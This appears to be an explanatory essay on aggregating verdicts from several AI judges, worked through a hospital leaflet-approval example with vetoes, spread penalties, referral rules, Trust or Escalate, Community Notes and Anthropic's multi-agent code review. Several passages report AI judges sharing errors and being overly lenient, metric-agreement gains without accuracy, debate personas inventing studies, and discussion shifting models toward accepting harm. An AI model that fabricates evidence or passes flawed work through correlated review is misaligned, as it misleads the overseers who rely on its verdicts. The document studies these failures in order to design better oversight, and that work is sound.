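Bernard Roy, a French mathematician, built vetoes into ELECTRE, a family of methods for decisions with several criteria that Roy began developing in the 1960s. One version, ELECTRE TRI, compares each item with the profile of a barely acceptable one. Suppose the hospital's profile is 0.70 on every concern, and it sets these limits for each judge:

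- If the score falls short of the profile by 0.05 or less, the judge fully supports the leaflet.
- If it falls short by 0.10 or more, the judge gives no support. Between 0.05 and 0.10, support declines gradually.
- If it falls short by 0.30 or more, the judge vetoes the leaflet.

The hospital approves a leaflet if judges with at least 0.75 of the weight support it and no judge vetoes it. Leaflet B has the support of judges with 0.85 of the weight, but its safety score falls short by 0.60, which triggers a veto. Leaflet C falls short by only 0.02 on each concern, so all the judges support it and it passes. A hospital worried about leaflet B would probably want this order.

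In the full method, the veto takes effect gradually. Suppose c is the support for the leaflet and d is the strength of one judge's opposition. d rises linearly from 0 at a shortfall of 0.10 to 1 at 0.30. If d is greater than c, the program multiplies the support by (1 − d)/(1 − c). If leaflet B's safety score were 0.45, d would be 0.75, which is less than the support of 0.85, so the leaflet would still pass. At 0.42, d would be 0.90 and the support would fall to 0.85 × 0.10/0.15 = 0.57, so the leaflet would fail.

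ELECTRE never adds one judge's score to another's, so the judges don't need a shared unit. But the hospital has to choose sensible limits for each judge's scale, which means setting several numbers instead of one threshold. The method also ignores how far a leaflet exceeds the profile, so a leaflet that scores 0.65 on everything gets the same support as a perfect one.

### Penalties for spread

A spread penalty lowers the combined score when the judges disagree:

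S − λσ, where σ = √(Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − S)²)

σ is the weighted standard deviation of the scores, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.5, leaflet B loses half of 0.29 and drops from 0.78 to 0.63. Leaflet A loses 0.01, and C loses nothing because its scores are all the same. Any λ above about 0.27 would keep B from being approved.

Unlike with a veto, a leaflet can still pass under a spread penalty when one judge scores it very low. If the other three judges gave leaflet B a perfect 1.00, its mean would be 0.865 and its standard deviation 0.32. Its score after the penalty would be 0.704, so B would pass despite a safety score of 0.10.

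The formula can also lower an item's result when one judge gives it a higher score. If all four judges give a leaflet 0.70, it just passes. If the safety judge then raises its score to 1.00, the mean rises to 0.745, but the penalty is 0.054, so the result is 0.691 and the leaflet fails. With λ = 0.5, this can happen whenever a judge with less than 20% of the weight scores an item higher than the others do, if the others all agree.

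The hospital can avoid this by counting only the scores below the mean when it calculates the spread. The formula becomes:

S − λ√(Σ wᵢ × min(0, sᵢ − S)²)

If λ is at most 1, raising a score never lowers the result. The safety judge's high score now raises the leaflet's result from 0.70 to 0.72, while leaflet B still fails with 0.65. There seems to be little reason to use the ordinary standard deviation when the purpose is to detect objections.

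### Approve, reject or refer

A low safety score can come from a real danger or a judge's misreading, and a person can often tell which by reading the leaflet. The referral rule in the table approves a leaflet if its mean score is at least 0.70 and no score is below 0.40, rejects it if the mean is below 0.60, and refers everything else to a pharmacist. Leaflet B goes to the pharmacist because its safety score is below 0.40, and leaflet C because its mean is just below 0.70.

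The engineer C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to decide. Let p be the probability that an item is acceptable and L_C the cost of having a person check it. If the person always decides correctly, the operator should:

- approve if p ≥ 1 − L_C / L_FA
- reject if p ≤ L_C / L_FR
- refer anything in between.

If a false approval carries a loss of 9, a false rejection a loss of 1 and a check a loss of 0.5, the hospital should approve when the probability that approval is correct is above 94%, reject when it is below 50%, and refer the rest for a check. If the loss from a check is 0.9 or more, deciding without one is always at least as good.

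This policy takes up pharmacists' time. In the hospital's earlier calibration table, only drafts that scored 0.85 or more were at least 94% likely to be fit for release, so the hospital would have to refer the drafts in the other three rows, which are three quarters of the total. If it doesn't have enough pharmacists, it has to give more weight to the time each check takes and refer fewer drafts.

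Referring only leaflets below the safety floor has a much lower cost. In the example with 1,000 leaflets, the pharmacist would read 67, at a cost of 33.5. Automatically rejecting all 67 would have a cost of 49, because 49 of them are safe. But if the pharmacist wrongly clears one of the 18 dangerous leaflets, the cost of referral rises to 42.5, and if two get through it is 51.5, which is worse than automatic rejection. Most of the objections are false alarms, so a busy pharmacist might start to clear leaflets without checking them carefully.

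### Does disagreement find the right cases?

*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of language models on riddles from different cultures, offers some evidence that disagreement between judges is a useful sign that a case should be referred. Two AI judges and two people marked models' answers. When the AI judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, the people also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the AI judges agreed. In the other 73%, the people agreed with each other and one AI judge disagreed with them both, so these cases are worth referring too.

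But the two AI judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and referring disagreements wouldn't find those. Both judges were too lenient with the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. They were also sometimes too strict. Each rejected 25% to 29% of answers that were valid but different from the expected one, compared with about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct.

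An operator with too many referrals might try rewriting the instructions until the judges agree more often. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five judges on three benchmarks. After Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the scoring instructions without using human labels, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. At the hospital, the same change would reduce referrals without making the verdicts more accurate.

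### Trust or Escalate

An operator can also refer items on which a single judge is unsure. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. Their judges compare two answers and choose the better one. The method has five steps:

1. The operator chooses how often accepted verdicts may disagree with the majority of human annotators (α, for example 10%), and how much risk of missing that target is tolerable (δ, also 10%).
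2. Each judge gives a verdict and a confidence. To get the confidence, the program prompts the model several times, each time with a few examples of one human annotator's preferences. It averages the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer and uses the higher average.
3. The program tests confidence thresholds on about 500 comparisons that people have already labelled. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it gradually. At each one, it counts the judge's errors and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It stops when that figure exceeds α and keeps the last threshold that passed.
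4. The cheapest judge evaluates each new item first. If its confidence is below its threshold, a stronger judge tries, and so on.
5. If no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

The third step is stricter than checking the observed error rate. Suppose 100 of the labelled items have a confidence of at least 0.95, and the judge is wrong about five of them. The true error rate could plausibly be as high as 9.1%, which is below 10%, so the threshold passes. With six errors, it would fail. Suppose lowering the threshold to 0.90 adds another 100 items and brings the total number of errors to 17. The observed error rate is 8.5%, but the true rate could well be above 10%, so the threshold stays at 0.95.

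Jung and colleagues prove that thresholds chosen this way meet the target with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the labelled and new items come from the same source. They tested this by splitting their data at random 1,000 times.

| Test | Target agreement with people | Items the system decided | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, GPT-4 decides everything | 90% | 100% | 0% |
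| Summaries, GPT-4 decides if its confidence is at least 0.90 | 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, *Trust or Escalate* | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, *Trust or Escalate* | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

To meet the guarantee, the system left 44% of the summaries undecided. People disagreed more about the chatbot answers that the system left undecided. On average, 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on those items, compared with 90.2% on the items that the system decided.

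The confidence measure works well, but only partly because it imitates different annotators. In a test with chatbot answers, GPT-4's ordinary probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Simulating annotators reduced this gap to 9.5 points, but giving the model examples with random labels reduced it to 11.3. Most of the gain therefore came from the examples or from averaging several prompts. With five simulated annotators, the chatbot test cost nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item, but with one it cost about a third less.

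The guarantee still held when Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested the system on answers from others. But the questions came from the same website, so the result doesn't show that a hospital could set its thresholds using leaflets about painkillers and then apply them to leaflets about chemotherapy.

The guarantee also counts wrong approvals and wrong rejections together, so a judge that approved every leaflet would meet a 90% target if only 5% were dangerous. The hospital should therefore test approvals separately and set a much lower limit on their error rate. To show that fewer than 1% of approved leaflets are flawed, with δ = 10%, it would need at least 230 labelled approvals without a single error. And the target is agreement with a majority of people, a measure that can make AI judges look better than they are, as He and colleagues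 found.

Later work has found a limit to what stronger judges can correct. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judging model was confidently wrong on 84 items. Language models judging the same items repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. *Trust or Escalate* would not have escalated these items, because the first judge was confident, but a second opinion would rarely have helped. *Decision Models* suggests that the instructions may clearly point to an answer that differs from the human label, or that the people may have disagreed, which would make some of the "errors" doubtful. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which also accepts confident verdicts and escalates uncertain ones, a person re-marked some items where the judges had contradicted the answer key.

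### Support from opposing groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking feature of the social network X, treats agreement between people who usually disagree as stronger evidence than a large majority. Users write notes on misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating as:

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is a constant, iᵤ is the generosity of user u, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale. The program infers this scale from past ratings, and it often resembles a political spectrum. iₙ measures the support for note n that isn't explained by the users' positions. The note appears publicly if iₙ is high enough.

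Suppose 80 raters from one camp all find a note helpful and 20 from the other camp all find it unhelpful. The note's average is 0.80, but it falls to 0.50 if each camp gets equal weight. A note that both camps rate 0.70 would then score higher. The algorithm has roughly this effect, because the term fᵤfₙ accounts for the difference between the camps.

The hospital can't estimate these positions from four judges that each score a different concern. It could use a simpler rule if its records showed that the accuracy and clarity judges usually agree with each other and disagree with the legal compliance and safety judges. The rule would require a weighted average of at least 0.70 from each pair. Leaflet B gets 0.93 from the first pair and 0.50 from the second, so it fails.

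Requiring two groups of judges to agree before an item is approved protects a minority only if the groups reflect real differences in perspective. If the judges in both groups run on the same model, they may agree because they share a mistake. The rule also blocks any item on which the groups never agree. Most proposed notes never appear for this kind of reason, which is tolerable because a note is optional, but blocking a leaflet that patients need is a serious problem.

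### Golden tickets

Some research funders let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a low average score. In the Danish Villum Foundation's Villum Experiment programme, a reviewer can use a "golden ticket" to select a proposal even if the other reviewers dislike it. The reasoning is that averaging favours safe proposals. A proposal that four reviewers each score 0.60 ranks above one scored 0.95, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.40, although the second may be more likely to lead to a breakthrough.

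Golden tickets make sense when the possible gain is large and the possible loss is limited to the grant. One more good leaflet helps only a little, but a dangerous one can injure someone. Under the rule in the table, the accuracy judge's 0.95 would approve leaflet B even if every other judge gave it a 0.

Tickets also have to be scarce. A human reviewer with one ticket has to choose carefully, but an AI judge that scores each item separately can give every item a 0.95. At Agents4Science, Gemini would probably have used far more tickets than the other reviewers. An operator could let each judge nominate its top item out of every hundred and have a person read the nominated items that the panel rejected. A ticket would then get an item a second look, which is much less risky than approving it.

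### Votes and vetoes in Anthropic's code review

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses both votes and vetoes to review changes to Claude Code, its programming tool. After automatic tests, several AI agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each reported bug, and the system ranks the bugs that survive the vote by severity. A separate review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change. A classifier then decides, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though changes to some parts of the code always need at least one.

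The agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, not on whether the change is good enough overall, so ten favourable opinions can't offset a confirmed bug. This is a sensible way to handle a faulty judge with a veto, because other agents check an objection before it can block anything. The hospital could likewise have two more models check whether leaflet B lacks the warning that the safety judge flagged as missing.

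Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. These figures don't show how much the voting contributed, since the process has many other layers. By contrast, findings in Anthropic's version for customers don't block a change.

Vetoes can also cause deadlock, because each correction can give the reviewers something new to object to. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by the software developer paddo (2026), reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Similarly, if a hospital's writing system and safety judge kept returning the same leaflet to each other, the hospital could send it to a pharmacist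 after the third attempt.

paddo objects that every reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude, so the agents that vote may share a blind spot with the agents that look for bugs. In paddo's own projects, other companies' models carried out 51 reviews of code changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of these reviews found a serious bug. About one in four of the other models' findings were wrong. The comparison is rough, as paddo acknowledges. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, and Claude decided which findings were correct. Still, it fits the evidence on shared errors, and it suggests that at least one of the agents checking an objection should come from a different developer.

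### When the judges talk first

An operator can have the judges discuss the item before they vote, instead of combining separate scores. Wei and colleagues found that discussion did not remove shared errors among AI reviewers. When the judges represent different values, there may be no error to remove, but discussion can still change the verdict.

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built ADEPT, a system in which AI personas debate a medical dilemma. In the dilemma, a region has 32 ventilators for 58 patients and must choose one of four allocation rules. Six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3 model, make opening statements, reply to each other and vote by secret ballot. Zohny ran one debate, then replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a legal adviser and a deontologist, who judges actions by duties instead of consequences.

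| Persona | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Intensive-care nurse | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Withdrawal allowed | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Both lottery for ties | (absent) |
| Legal adviser | (absent) | Lottery for ties |
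| Deontologist | (absent) | No withdrawal |

Both panels voted four to two for the same rule, which ranks patients by their chance of survival and uses a weighted lottery to break ties for the last ventilator. But three of the four personas that took part in both debates changed their votes. In the first debate, the consequentialist favoured moving ventilators to patients with better prospects because this would save more lives. In the second, after the legal adviser argued that this could be unlawful, the consequentialist also considered the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and the effect on staff, and switched sides.

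An operator who kept only the totals would think that changing the members had made no difference. But Zohny ran each panel only once, with some randomness in the model's output, so a rerun with the same members might also have changed some votes. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny adds that the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist, so a persona can persuade the others with an invented fact.

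Discussion can shift moral verdicts even when all the panel members are copies of the same model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to harm someone for a greater benefit to others. Each model first answered alone, then discussed the dilemmas for six rounds with one or two copies of itself.

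The groups found direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, more acceptable, and the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings of less direct harm, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Human groups show a similar shift, but Keshmirian and colleagues found that the reasons differed between models. Some groups became more willing to cause harm, and some became more accepting of breaking a rule when the benefit was large.

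The shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since people disagree about such dilemmas, but it is a problem for an operator because nobody chose it. If the hospital has tested its safety judge alone and decided how much weight to give its score, a discussion could make the judge more tolerant of risk than it was in the test. A safer procedure is to collect private scores first, use those for the decision, and let the judges read each other's reasons only to find facts that one of them missed. If a judge then gives a different score, the hospital can keep both scores and have someone check the fact that led to the change.

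### Choosing the members and recording dissent

Both ADEPT debates depended on who took part, as does any panel of perspectives. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues made the choice of participants explicit with a method called jury learning. They trained a model to predict whether each annotator would label a comment toxic. The operator then specifies a jury, such as one with six women and six men or one with a certain number of people from a group the comment targets, and the model predicts its verdict. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

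Jury learning lets other people see and challenge the choice of jury, though it doesn't show which jury is right. Its predictions can also be wrong, especially for groups with few annotators in the data. A hospital can be just as open without predicting anyone's opinion. It can publish the list of judges, the concern each one represents, their weights and floors, and who approved them. A patients' group might then notice that no judge checks whether a leaflet makes sense to someone with poor eyesight or limited English.

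Recording dissent is the easiest of these rules to adopt because it doesn't change the verdict. ADEPT stores every prompt, argument and vote, so a reader can find the case for the losing option. Lucas and colleagues argue that an evaluation should report the variance of AI judges' scores alongside the main result. For leaflet B, a useful record would include the four scores, the safety judge's reason, the version of each model, and the name of the person who accepted or overruled the objection.

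A record like this lets the hospital learn from its decisions. If a pharmacist later checks the overruled objections and a random sample of the leaflets that drew no objection, the hospital can estimate how often the safety judge is right when it objects and how often it misses a problem. The hospital needs both figures to decide whether that judge should have a veto. The record can't replace a floor or a referral, though, because it doesn't protect a patient if nobody reads it before the leaflet goes out.
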